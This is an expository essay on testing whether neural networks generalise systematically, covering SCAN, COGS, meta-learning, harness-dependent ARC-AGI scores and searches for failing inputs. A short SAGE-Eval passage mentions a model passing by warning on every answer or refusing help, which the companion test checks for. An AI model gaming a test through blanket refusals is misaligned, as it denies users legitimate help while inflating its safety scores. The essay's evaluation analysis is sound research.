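A third remedy is to keep the test questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with part of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests in which the solver has to work out unstated rules. Secrecy prevents a model from having read the exact questions, as long as nobody leaks them. But testers usually have to send the questions to the company that runs a commercial model, and ARC Prize calls the set it uses for verified scores "semi-private". Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the questions for wrong answers or searching the web for similar puzzles. And it doesn't stop developers from practising on public puzzles of the same kind. A private test therefore holds out specific items, but it holds out a kind of problem only to the extent that those items differ from the public ones.

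Researchers can control all of a model's training data by training it from scratch, as Qi and colleagues did with TranSGrid. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on a world of 40,000 invented facts. The networks learned every fact separately, but 2,000 of the facts never appeared in a training question that combined two facts, such as the birth year of somebody's wife. After very long training, a network could combine these facts as well. The researchers then taught it 2,000 new facts. It could often use a new fact for the first step of a question but failed when it needed the new fact for the second step. Nothing the network had read elsewhere can explain either result. However, these were small networks of a special design, which reuse the same parameters at successive stages of processing, so the results may not apply to a model that has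 read the web.

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, test for compositionality without holding out any examples. In their task, a string of four letters determines a grid of 16 cells, and each letter fixes four of the cells. They show a model all 16 possible strings with their grids and ask for a program that reproduces them. A program that uses a separate rule for each letter scores close to 100, while one that lists the 16 cases scores 0, even though it makes no mistakes.

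OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled one row, but only 0.7 when each letter controlled four cells scattered at random. It still made almost no errors on the scattered version, so its programs there were practically lookup tables. The best of the 11 models on that version, Gemini 2.5, averaged 10. The newest of these models date from early 2025. Leakage matters much less here because nothing in the test is hidden. But the score describes the rule a model writes down, which might differ from the one it follows when it answers questions itself. Finding the scattered pattern is also a separate puzzle.

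### Scores that belong to a whole system

Even when a test is perfectly controlled, it may be unclear whether the score reflects the model alone or also the software around it. Developers increasingly run language models inside a harness, which is software that decides what the model sees at each step, stores its notes and carries out its actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on 3 September 2026, reports two scores for the same model on the same test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context.

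The 62.7 per cent is the figure to use when comparing Astra with other models, because they all get the same help. The 99.9 per cent shows that Astra combined with OpenAI's features can solve nearly everything in the test, so such tasks are not beyond AI systems. It does not show that Astra would do as well in another harness, or that another model would do as well in this one. Neither figure isolates what the network itself has learned. The better harness may have served as pencil and paper, in which case the lower score partly reflects limited memory. But a harness can also supply a method for solving the tasks, and we can't tell from the two scores alone which this one did.

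Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, treat this as an advantage. In their preferred harness, a long document stays outside the model. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a language model and combines the answers. They call a task "locally in-distribution" if every call resembles the model's training data, even though the whole task is new.

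They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often did better in training than it did with one, but improved less on the long tasks. With their harness, scores on the long tasks closely followed training scores. The harness also helped when they trained on one subject and tested on another, for example when they trained the model to find texts in a similar style and tested it on finding similar mathematical problems.

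For the system, this is length generalisation in the full sense, and it supports claim 2 about the system. The network inside has a much easier task, because the harness turns one unfamiliar input into many familiar ones. On some tasks the model wrote a short program that works at any length. The explanation that the calls are familiar needs some caution. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the main model's steps on long tasks resembled its successful steps in training. For the calls on individual pieces, however, they checked whether the model got them right, not whether it had seen anything similar. "Familiar" then comes close to meaning "something the model can do", and it's no surprise that a system succeeds when it can do all the parts and combines them correctly.

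### Known safety facts in new situations

*SAGE-Eval*, presented in 2025, tests whether models apply well-established safety facts, which they are assumed to have seen in training, when a user doesn't mention the danger. In one example, a parent packing melon balls for a 10-month-old's lunch asks what else to include. A good answer warns that melon balls are a choking hazard before suggesting other foods. The test covers 104 facts from reputable organisations, in seven areas such as medicine and outdoor activities, with about 100 prompts per fact and 10,428 in total.

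The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed only 58 per cent of the facts. That model dates from early 2025, so the figure doesn't describe present systems. The figure also depends on how often a model must give the warning to pass. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a scoring method in which a language model judges each response by vote and a curve shows what share of the facts reaches each pass rate. A model that gives a warning in 95 of 100 cases would pass if the required rate were 90 per cent and fail if it were 99 per cent. The judge can make mistakes, unlike the short programs that check SCAN.

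Leakage is less of a worry in SAGE-Eval than in COGS. If a model's training data included the fact that melon balls are dangerous for babies and the model still gives no warning, it has failed to apply that fact. This conclusion holds only if the model can state the fact when asked directly. Even then, the model may have learned to answer only the question asked, which is a different fault from failing to connect the fact to the situation. Passes are harder to interpret because parents discuss melon balls online, and no one can tell which of the test situations are new to a model. A model could also pass by adding warnings to every answer or refusing to help. Safe-SAGE-Eval, a companion set of harmless requests from the same areas, checks for this.

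## What does passing a systematic generalisation test show?

Passing both SAGE-Eval and Safe-SAGE-Eval is much better evidence than passing SAGE-Eval alone, because a model that adds a warning to every answer should fail Safe-SAGE-Eval. More generally, a pass supports the claim that a model follows the intended rule only to the extent that a model following a different rule would have failed.

### The likelihood ratio

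Bayes' theorem lets us write this down exactly. Let I be the hypothesis that the model follows the intended rule, and R the hypothesis that it follows one particular rival rule. Then

P(I | pass) / P(R | pass) = [P(I) / P(R)] × [P(pass | I) / P(pass | R)]

The left side is the odds of I against R after a pass, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before the test. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a model with the intended rule would pass divided by the chance that a model with the rival rule would. A ratio of 100 multiplies the odds by 100, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged even if the model's score is perfect.

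Suppose developers train a model on sums of ten-digit numbers but leave out every sum with a 7 above an 8 in the tens column. They then test it on 20 of the missing sums, picked at random, and count 19 or more right answers as a pass. They consider two things the model may have learned instead of correct addition. It may have learned a separate table of digit pairs for each column, with no entry for 7 above 8 in the table for the tens column. Or it may add correctly except that it loses any carry that has to pass through five columns in a row. All the numbers below are invented, except those in the last column, which are calculated from the others.

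| Hypothesis | Probability before the test | Chance of a pass | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct addition | 20% | 95% | 33% |
| Separate table for each column | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Addition that loses long carries | 40% | 95% | 66% |

A pass is 95 times as likely if the model has learned correct addition as it is if the model has learned the separate tables. It therefore moves the odds between the two from 2 to 1 against correct addition to 47.5 to 1 in its favour. But a pass is equally likely under correct addition and the lost-carry rule, because 20 random sums will almost certainly contain no long carry, so the lost-carry rule remains twice as probable as correct addition.

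Testing 2,000 of the missing sums instead of 20 would hardly help. Testing ten sums that have a long carry and no 7 above an 8 in the tens column would be far better. If a model that loses long carries has a 1 per cent chance of passing this second test, and the other two have a 95 per cent chance, then the probability that the model has learned correct addition rises to 96 per cent when it passes this test too.

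Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model. The formula is still useful because testers must list the rivals and work out what each would do on the test to apply it. Only live rivals matter, meaning rules that a model of this kind had some real chance of learning from this training. A finite test always leaves some rivals unexcluded, but most of these are too contrived to be live. This approach can fail if testers overlook a live rival.

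Psychologists have made this mistake with animals. Vegner and colleagues describe a task in which an animal sees, for example, two red shapes and has to match them with two blue shapes rather than one red and one blue. Researchers treated success as evidence that the animal could reason about sameness. Later experiments showed that some animals solved the task by responding to how varied a set of items was, which requires no reasoning about relations.

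Vegner and colleagues work out which rivals a split excludes by using a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner with weak systematicity can understand a familiar word in a new sentence only if it has seen the word in the same grammatical position before. A learner with quasi-systematicity can also do this inside embedded clauses. A learner with strong systematicity can understand words in positions where it has never seen them. Vegner and colleagues suspect that SCAN's random split requires only weak systematicity, since the training data contain nearly every word in every position. The "jump" split excludes a learner with only weak systematicity, because "jump" never occurs inside a longer command in training.

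### Lake and Baroni's meta-learning experiment

Five years after they introduced SCAN, Lake and Baroni reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that a standard Transformer could match people on a test of this kind. They claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They used meta-learning, which gives a network practice at learning by training it on a long series of small learning problems, called episodes.

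Each episode has its own miniature language for describing rows of coloured circles. Some words name colours, so "dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Others, called function words, change or rearrange the circles that neighbouring words stand for. The language in the main experiment has three function words, which are also nonsense words, but Goodale and Mascarenhas call them "thrice", "surround" and "after". "Dax thrice" gives three red circles, "wif surround dax" gives green, red, green, and "dax after lug" gives blue, red.

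Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 study examples and tested them on 10 new queries. They held out a fourth colour word, "zup", which appeared in only one study example, alone and paired with its colour, just as "jump" appears only alone in SCAN's training data. Every query combined "zup" with at least one function word. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent of the time when the answer was longer than any in the study examples.

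Lake and Baroni trained the network, which has about 1.4 million parameters, on 100,000 episodes whose function words had randomly generated meanings. For the test, they fixed its parameters and gave it the study examples together with each query. The best of ten training runs got every query right when they took its most probable answer. When they instead drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, it got 82.4 per cent right, and 77.8 per cent when the correct answer was longer than any in the study examples.

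This result is strong evidence against some rival explanations. Lake and Baroni also trained the same kind of network in the ordinary way, on the 14 study examples alone, and it got none of the queries right in any of ten runs. A network that only memorised the study examples would therefore have failed. The test language was also new to the meta-trained network, because Lake and Baroni had excluded its set of rules from training, even in versions with different words and colours.

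The network's resemblance to people is weaker evidence. Lake and Baroni trained it on a typical human mistake instead of the right answer in a fifth of the cases, a share they chose to match how often people had been wrong. Any network that learned its training data well would therefore be right about 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it reached its answers as people do. The training also included particular kinds of mistake, such as treating every word as a colour word. The network still didn't reproduce the human pattern exactly, since that mistake made up 56.3 per cent of its errors and 24.4 per cent of people's.

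We should also allow for the choice of the best run. If a rival had a one in ten chance of passing in each run, the best of ten independent runs would pass about 65 per cent of the time. Lake and Baroni report in their supplement that the average run got 92.9 per cent right, so choosing the best run explains the rise from 92.9 to 100 per cent but not the high average.

A more serious rival explanation is that the network has learned patterns from its training episodes and uses the study examples only to find out which word stands for what. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside to monitor training. In 179 of them, the combination of function-word meanings had already occurred in training with different words. A network that had learned those combinations could do well on those episodes.

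Lake and Baroni's supplement contains a partial answer. They tested 26 function-word meanings that had never occurred in training, and their three best networks each got more than 99 per cent of the queries right. The networks had therefore learned more than a list of complete meanings. But the queries only applied the new word to pairs of colour words, and every new meaning used eight circles, the most that training had allowed. The networks may therefore have learned only to handle any meaning of a familiar length in short queries.

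### A hundred new queries

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this with 100 more queries, which they generated at random using Lake and Baroni's code. They kept Lake and Baroni's language and study examples, and tried each query with every pairing of words and colours. They chose the version of the network that had trained only on right answers, because it had generalised best. It answered 51 queries correctly under every pairing, 24 under only some pairings, and 25 under none.

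They closely examined one of these failures, on the query "dax surround zup after zup thrice". If dax is red and zup is yellow, the right answer is three yellow circles followed by red, yellow, red. With the study examples in their original order, the network gave the right answer for 1,993 of 4,320 pairings, or 46 per cent.

Lake and Baroni had used a very similar query, "zup surround zup after zup thrice", and the network had passed it. The correct answer is six yellow circles. A network would also give six yellow circles if it put the two halves in the wrong order, or if it first worked out "zup after zup thrice" and then put a zup on either side, so the likelihood ratio for these two mistakes is 1. Another of the ten original queries does depend on order, and "dax surround zup" and "after zup thrice" both have close equivalents among the ten. So the network had handled each piece correctly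 but often failed to combine them.

Its success also depended on which colour was held out. It got this query right 62 per cent of the time when the colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. A system that applies a rule to any colour word would do equally well with both. Goodale and Mascarenhas count this difference as a failure of systematicity in its own right.

Lake suggested to them by email that the original order of the study examples might be unusually hard for the network. When they shuffled the examples, its accuracy on this query rose from 46 to 64 per cent, so the fixed order accounted for part of the failure. But more than a third of the answers were still wrong, and the order carries no information about what the words mean. In 2023, Lake and Baroni had themselves called GPT-4's performance on the task "fragile" after its score fell from 58 to 14 per cent when they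 put the examples in random order.

One kind of wrong answer is partly excusable because the query has a second possible reading, in which "surround" applies to everything after it. Goodale and Mascarenhas say that also accepting this reading would raise the network's accuracy to 70 per cent with the study examples in their original order and 86 per cent with them shuffled. But in those examples, "surround" only joins two single colour words.

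They also changed "thrice" to mean repeating a colour some other number of times. The network could learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, though it did worse as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. All the function words in its training had produced between two and eight circles. For numbers outside that range, it failed even when the query was identical to a study example and it only had to copy that example's answer.

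No training answer had more than eight circles, so the network's failure at nine might reflect a limit on the length of its answers rather than a failure to grasp the rule. But such a limit can't explain its failure with a single circle, or the result of another experiment, in which Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any function words of length four. That network could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had practised both shorter and longer rules. This is strong evidence for the rival explanation that the network has learned particular lengths, since a learner with a general idea of repetition would have no trouble with a length between those it had practised.

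Woydt and colleagues found further failures among the episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside. They ran each query ten times, and in the three worst episodes the network got only 41, 52 and 54 per cent right. In the worst episode, it often confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". We should expect a few low scores among 200 episodes. The network also seems to have been the version trained on human mistakes, so some of its errors would be ones it was trained to imitate, but Lake and Baroni had not trained it to confuse "twice" with "thrice".

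It is unclear how people would do on the new queries, because Lake and Baroni's participants saw only the original ten, and Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail in the same way as the network, but concede that they might. People got about a fifth of the original answers wrong, so they would presumably make some mistakes on longer or more awkward queries. It would be more surprising if their mistakes depended on whether the held-out colour was yellow. Until someone tests people on the new queries, the evidence that the network generalises as people do is limited to ten queries in one language.

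The closest thing to a published reply by Lake or Baroni predates the critique. In 2023 they wrote that meta-learning succeeds when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but won't by itself let a standard network handle unfamiliar kinds of episode. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice*, say the same and suggest training larger models on more varied problems. They also defend the reliance on practice. In their view, researchers have underestimated what networks can do because ordinary training provides neither an incentive to answer systematically nor a chance to practise doing so.

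That position fits the results for one and nine repetitions, since the network had never practised rules of those lengths. It explains less well why the network got 49 queries wrong under some or all pairings. Those queries used the same three function words, with the same meanings and study examples, as the ten queries it had passed.

I would still not dismiss the original result.

The network answered 51 random queries correctly under every pairing of words and colours, which cannot be luck. Ordinary training on the study examples had produced no right answers. The network can infer the meaning of a new colour word from a single example and use it in many queries of a familiar kind, so claim 2 holds for a fairly narrow kind of input. The ten original queries could not distinguish this narrow version of claim 2 from the much stronger claim that the network applies the rules wherever they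 apply.

### Passing one test and failing another

Lake and Baroni also used meta-learning to fix the failures on SCAN. On the "jump" split, their network's error rate was 0.22 per cent, compared with 99.27 per cent for the same kind of network with ordinary training. On two other splits that combine familiar words in new ways, meta-learning reduced the error rate from 51 to 0.04 per cent and from 100 to 0.06 per cent.

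To achieve this, they shuffled the meanings of six words, including "jump", "walk" and "left", from one training episode to the next. "Jump" might mean LOOK in one episode and RUN in another, so the network had to work out the current meaning from ten study examples. The shuffling supplies the missing evidence that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk", because each word takes on the meanings of all the others. It also puts commands such as "jump twice" into training, usually with a different meaning. A pass shows that the network has learned to treat these six words as interchangeable, as it was trained to do.

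The same method did not help on tests that need a different skill. The network got every answer wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three structural tests in COGS, although its error rate on the COGS lexical tests was only 0.87 per cent. Lake and Baroni had those lexical tests in mind when they chose which classes of word to shuffle, and they acknowledge that the shuffling was not enough for longer answers or new sentence structures.

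Other methods may pass SCAN for even less interesting reasons. According to Vegner and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that simple modelling tricks are enough for a good score, without structured representations or any systematicity. If so, a high SCAN score is little evidence that a model doesn't rely on such tricks.

In *CTL++*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) found a network that could handle longer inputs but not new combinations. Their task uses eight symbols and a set of functions, each defined by a fixed table that maps every symbol to a symbol. Given "d a b 3", the network should apply b to 3, then a to the result, then d to that result. An older version of the task trains networks on short chains of functions and tests them on longer ones. A modified Transformer called the neural data router and a recurrent network that reads the chain in both directions both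 solve this version perfectly.

Csordás and colleagues divided the functions into two groups. Training chains alternated between the groups, while each held-out chain used functions from only one group. The networks were also trained on each function on its own. All of them scored 100 per cent on new alternating chains. On the held-out chains, the recurrent network averaged 95 per cent, the neural data router 34 per cent and an ordinary Transformer 21 per cent. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent. The router had generalised to longer chains, but its perfect score on them was poor evidence that it could apply any function to the output of any other.

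The two tests also rank the networks differently. The router and the recurrent network tie on the older test but are 61 points apart on the new one. Sun and colleagues likewise found low agreement between their 18 splits. With only six kinds of model to rank, any two splits could easily agree or disagree by chance, but the average agreement should be much higher if all the splits measured one general ability to combine familiar parts. Passing one split is therefore mainly evidence about the kind of combination it holds out.

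### Equal scores and different generalisation

Two networks with the same design, training data and test score can generalise differently. Csordás and colleagues also reversed their experiment, training on chains that stayed within one group and testing on chains that alternated. They trained each design 25 times, changing only the random seed, which sets, among other things, the starting values of the parameters.

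Nearly every run of the neural data router scored 100 per cent on new chains of the kind used in training. On the alternating chains, only 8 of the 25 runs scored above 95 per cent, and the average was 75 per cent. The ordinary Transformer had the same average, with 5 runs above 95 per cent. Successful and unsuccessful runs alike passed the in-distribution test, so passing it was almost no evidence that a run would handle alternating chains (the likelihood ratio was about 1).

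Lake and Baroni's ten runs varied in a similar way. They averaged 95.3 per cent on the episodes kept aside during training, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, and 92.9 per cent on the ten queries with "zup", with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The runs would have looked nearly identical from the first set of scores alone. A pass by one trained network is therefore limited evidence about the next network from the same recipe, and testers who want to make a claim about the recipe have to train several networks and report every run.

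## How do searches find failing inputs in models with near-perfect test scores?

In a search for failing inputs, the tester can use the model's earlier answers to decide what to try next. A systematic generalisation test instead uses a fixed list of inputs, which its builders usually choose before they know how a particular model will answer.

### Candidates, oracles and scores

Any search needs a source of candidate inputs and an oracle to judge the answers. The simplest method is to choose inputs at random, as Goodale and Mascarenhas did for their hundred extra queries. This works well when failures are common. But a tester would need to try about 44,000 random ten-digit sums, on average, to find one mistake in the adder that loses long carries. To find rare failures faster, a person can design candidates around a suspected weakness, or a program can generate them by altering earlier ones.

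A program that alters earlier candidates also needs a score to pick the most promising ones. Scoring answers only as right or wrong works poorly when nearly all of them are right, because most candidates tie. The probability that the model assigns to the right answer can be more useful. If that probability is 99 per cent for one sum and 80 per cent for another, the model probably gets both right, but altering the 80 per cent sum is more likely to lead to a failure.

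The oracle is often the hardest part to supply, because nobody has a list of right answers for every possible translation or summary. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recounts how T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed a way around it in 1998, called metamorphic testing. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the answers are related as they should be, without needing to know whether any of them is right.

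Someone without a calculator could test an adder in this way by asking for 9,999,999,998 + 1 and then for 9,999,999,999 + 1. The second answer should be one more than the first. If it isn't, at least one answer is wrong. This requirement is called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines it formally as R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, a set of permitted combinations of n inputs and their n outputs. In this example n is 2, and a combination is in R if raising one of the numbers by one raises the answer by one.

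A single relation can check any number of automatically generated pairs, so testing takes little manual work. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, implemented 36 relations and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, far more than they could have marked by hand. The substitutivity and localism tests that Hupkes and colleagues built work on the same principle, since they check only whether a network's two answers agree.

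A metamorphic relation is a weaker check than an answer key, however. An adder that loses long carries gives the same answer to a + b as to b + a, so a tester who only swapped the numbers would never catch the error. A relation can also fail to hold for some inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* proposes that replacing a word with a synonym of the same sentiment should not change whether a program classifies a review as positive or negative. The tester then has to be sure that the sentiment is the same. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" both mean low in price, but "a cheap hotel" may well be a complaint.

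### Long carries in the Neural GPU

The adder that loses long carries is invented, but *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) describes real networks that behave much like it. The Neural GPU is a network that applies the same few operations repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs, so in principle it can handle numbers of any length. Kaiser and Sutskever, who introduced it in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), trained it to multiply binary numbers of up to 20 digits, then tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 digits and saw no errors.

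Price and colleagues trained networks of this kind to add 20-digit numbers. The successful ones got more than 99 per cent of random 100-digit sums exactly right. But when the researchers constructed decimal sums with long carries, most networks became unreliable once a carry had to travel more than about six columns. Random tests are very unlikely to reveal this, because only about one random 100-digit sum in 240,000 contains a carry that has to pass through seven columns in a row.

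Training on examples with long carries helped only with carries up to the length of the training numbers. After this training, the networks usually handled a carry of 20 digits but not one of 30.

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal adder 1,121 times with different random seeds and recorded how long a carry had to be before each network got more than half its answers wrong. For 94 per cent of the networks, that length was between 7 and 9 digits. For 5.5 per cent it was at least 33, and the best network reached 112. They estimated by rough extrapolation that finding a network that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts.

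Networks that erred on fewer than 1 per cent of multiplications of random 100-digit numbers could still fail on very easy products written in an unusual way. One network answered 2 × 2 correctly but failed when both 2s had 99 leading zeros. When Price and colleagues padded all 100 products of two single digits this way, one network failed on 38 of them. Networks with different seeds failed on different padded products, so combining several networks could remove these errors, but not the errors on long carries, which all the networks made.

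Finding these failures took no special software, because anyone who knows column addition can guess that long carries might cause trouble. But a tester who relies on such guesses will find only the kinds of failure that somebody thinks of.

### Simple integrals that a strong integrator gets wrong

Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, used both designed tests and an automatic search. They studied a Transformer that Lample and Charton had trained in 2019 to find integrals. An integral of a function is another function whose derivative, or rate of change, is the original one. For example, x³/3 is an integral of x², because the derivative of x³/3 is x². Checking an integral is usually routine, even when finding it is very hard. As an oracle, Welleck and colleagues used the algebra program SymPy, which differentiated each answer and compared the result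 with the original function. In all but one setting, they counted an answer as right if SymPy ran out of time.

The network writes its answers one symbol at a time. It uses beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step and returns a ranked list of complete ones. The network scored 95.6, 99.5 and 99.6 per cent on Lample and Charton's three test sets, counting a question as solved if any of the top ten answers was right.

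Welleck and colleagues first tested the network on integrating very simple functions with whole numbers up to 100, a range that the training data cover well. The network made no mistakes on functions like 7x, but its top answer was wrong for 28.2 per cent of functions like 30cos(39x) and 45.5 per cent of functions like 26x⁴². It integrated 26x⁴² correctly but got 53x⁴² wrong, although integrating either one means raising the power to 43 and dividing by 43.

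They also took questions from Lample and Charton's validation set that the network had answered correctly and multiplied each function by a whole number. This multiplies the integral by the same number, but the network's top answer to the new questions was wrong 16.3 per cent of the time.

The next test used sums of functions that the network could integrate individually. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so someone who knows this rule and both integrals only has to add them. The table gives the share of sums for which the network's top answer was wrong.

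| Functions in the sum | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of x, such as x²⁰⁹ | 84.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Simple functions with numbers up to 100 | 29.2% | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Questions from the validation set | 15.0% | 43.6% | 79.2% |

For example, the network integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly but gave x²⁰⁵/205 as the integral of their sum. Checking more of its answers helped only a little, since none of its top 50 answers was right for 70.8 per cent of the sums of two powers.

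The 84.9 per cent figure probably exaggerates the network's trouble with addition. The powers in this test involve numbers up to 1,000, but 99.4 per cent of the positive whole numbers in a sample of the training data were between 1 and 100. Unfamiliar numbers may have made the sums harder, though they are not the whole explanation, because the network could integrate each power alone. This objection does not apply to the 29.2 per cent failure rate for simple functions or to the figures for validation questions. For the validation questions, Welleck and colleagues used only short functions so that the sums would not be longer than the network's training examples.

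The network also failed more often on longer functions. It had trained on functions with up to 15 operations, and its top answer was wrong for 1.6 per cent of new functions within that range. When Welleck and colleagues tested it on functions with up to 35 operations, the failure rate rose to 59.2 per cent.

### An automatic search with a genetic algorithm

To find failures that nobody had thought of, Welleck and colleagues wrote a program called SAGGA. It is a genetic algorithm, which means that it repeatedly makes random changes to its candidates and builds on the best ones. With its standard settings, the search goes as follows:

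1. Start with four simple functions: 1, x, x + 1 and x² + x + 1.
2. Make 1,000 new functions through random changes, such as replacing a number, changing an operation or adding a term. Every change has to leave a valid function.
3. Have the network integrate each new function, check its top answer with SymPy and give the function a score.
4. Save the functions that score at least 0.01 in an archive.
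5. Sort the candidates into ten groups of similar functions, and choose the highest-scoring ones in each group as the starting functions for the next round.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the archive holds 1,000 functions.

The score, which they call fitness, is

F(x) = m(x) / |x|

where m(x) is 1 if the network's top answer to the function x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and |x| is the length of the function in symbols. A failure with 5 symbols scores 0.2 and one with 20 symbols scores 0.05, while any function that the network integrates correctly scores 0. The formula therefore favours short failures, which people can understand more easily. The grouping in step 5 keeps the search from concentrating on small variations of one failure.

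This score doesn't help find a first failure, because every function that the network gets right scores 0. The search relies on random changes to produce some failures that it can build on. Random changes produced enough failures in this network for the standard search to fill its archive in three rounds of about four minutes each. The score would be nearly useless for a model that failed once in a million tries.

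In one run, SAGGA could change only the numbers in nine simple functions. The failures it found included constants. The integral of −104 is −104x, but the network answered x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625. It integrated −103 correctly. It also failed on functions such as 2x⁴² + 22, although it got 2x⁴² + 21 right. In a run that started from trigonometric functions, the network failed on 13cos(19x), although it could integrate 13cos(18x). Welleck and colleagues suspect that the network struggles to follow a simple rule consistently because it tends to write long, roundabout answers.

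Some other finds are less informative. When SAGGA could make any kind of change, it produced 169sin(4x)/x, whose integral requires a special function that was missing from the training data, and multiples of xˣ, whose integral, as far as Welleck and colleagues know, can't be written as a formula. SymPy will reject any answer to these problems, but the network had no right answer to find. These functions lie outside the domain of the rule that Lample and Charton trained the network on, so they don't count as failing inputs here.

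The same problem may affect a variant of the search that looked for failures close to ten validation questions. Welleck and colleagues replaced 1/|x| in the formula with 1/d, where d is the distance to the nearest of the ten questions, measured with a language model trained on scientific text. One of the "nearby" failures replaces tan(x) with tan(17x²). The text changes little, but tan(17x²) seems to have no integral that can be written with ordinary functions.

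### Model errors and decoding errors

Beam search, rather than the network, might cause a wrong top answer. It can drop the beginning of the right answer even if the network would have given the complete answer the highest probability. Welleck and colleagues call this a search error, though "decoding error" avoids confusion with the search for failing inputs. In a model error, the network gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, so even a perfect search for the most probable answer would return a wrong one.

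To distinguish the two, they first extended the list to 500 answers for a set of simple exponential functions. When none of the 500 was right, the top answer had an average probability of about 94 per cent, and the whole list accounted for more than 99 per cent of the probability. Any right answer outside the list must therefore have been far less probable than the wrong answer at the top.

They also examined ordinary validation questions on which the network's top answer was wrong. In 91.6 per cent of these cases, the network gave the known correct answer a lower probability than its top answer. This comparison isn't quite conclusive, because the same integral can take several correct forms and the network might have given another of them a higher probability than its top answer. Together, though, the two checks make it unlikely that decoding caused more than a small share of the failures.

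A longer list of answers still helps if someone checks every one, and the network with a checker integrates simple functions much better than the network alone. For the exponential functions, the failure rate fell from about 30 per cent with only the top answer to about 3 per cent with 500 answers.

### Queries to a recurrent network

SAGGA alters inputs more or less blindly, without using the network's internal states. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used those states to guide the search. Their networks had the simpler task of classifying strings of characters by whether they belong to some language, such as the set of valid email addresses.

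Their method tries to reconstruct the rule a network follows as a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. The machine moves from state to state as it reads each character, then accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. For instance, two states are enough to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that can reconstruct an unknown automaton exactly if a teacher answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the proposed automaton classifies wrongly.

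L* starts with a one-state automaton. It uses membership queries to determine what should happen after each possible next character, and adds a state whenever it finds that two strings leading to the same state need different treatment. When its records are complete and consistent, it submits the automaton in an equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, L* uses it to refine the automaton and repeats the process.

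Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string, but answering an equivalence query exactly would mean checking that the network and the automaton agree on unboundedly many strings. So they approximated equivalence queries with a second automaton, which they built from the network's internal state, a list of numbers that a recurrent network updates after each character. They divided the possible lists into regions and treated each region as one state of the second automaton.

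When the two automata disagree about a string, running the network on that string shows which automaton is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the automaton made of regions is wrong, Weiss and colleagues split a region to make that automaton more accurate, then continue.

In this procedure, a counterexample is an input on which the network and the automaton disagree, so it is not necessarily a mistake by the network. To tell whether the network is wrong, the tester has to check its answer against the language it was meant to learn.

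Balanced brackets provide examples of both cases. A string is balanced if every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later, so "(a(b))" is balanced and "(a))b(" is not. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on about 44,700 strings of letters and brackets, with brackets nested up to 11 levels deep, until it classified all of them correctly. No finite automaton can recognise every balanced string, because it would need a different state for every depth. L* therefore built automata that worked only to a limited depth. Each counterexample was a string that the network classified correctly and the automaton did not, and L* used it to build an automaton that could handle one more level.

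This continued until the automata could handle eight levels. The method took about 11 seconds to find the next-to-last counterexample, an unbalanced string that the network accepted. For comparison, Weiss and colleagues also answered equivalence queries by trying up to 1,000 random strings of each length. This found only two counterexamples in 400 seconds, and the network had classified both correctly.

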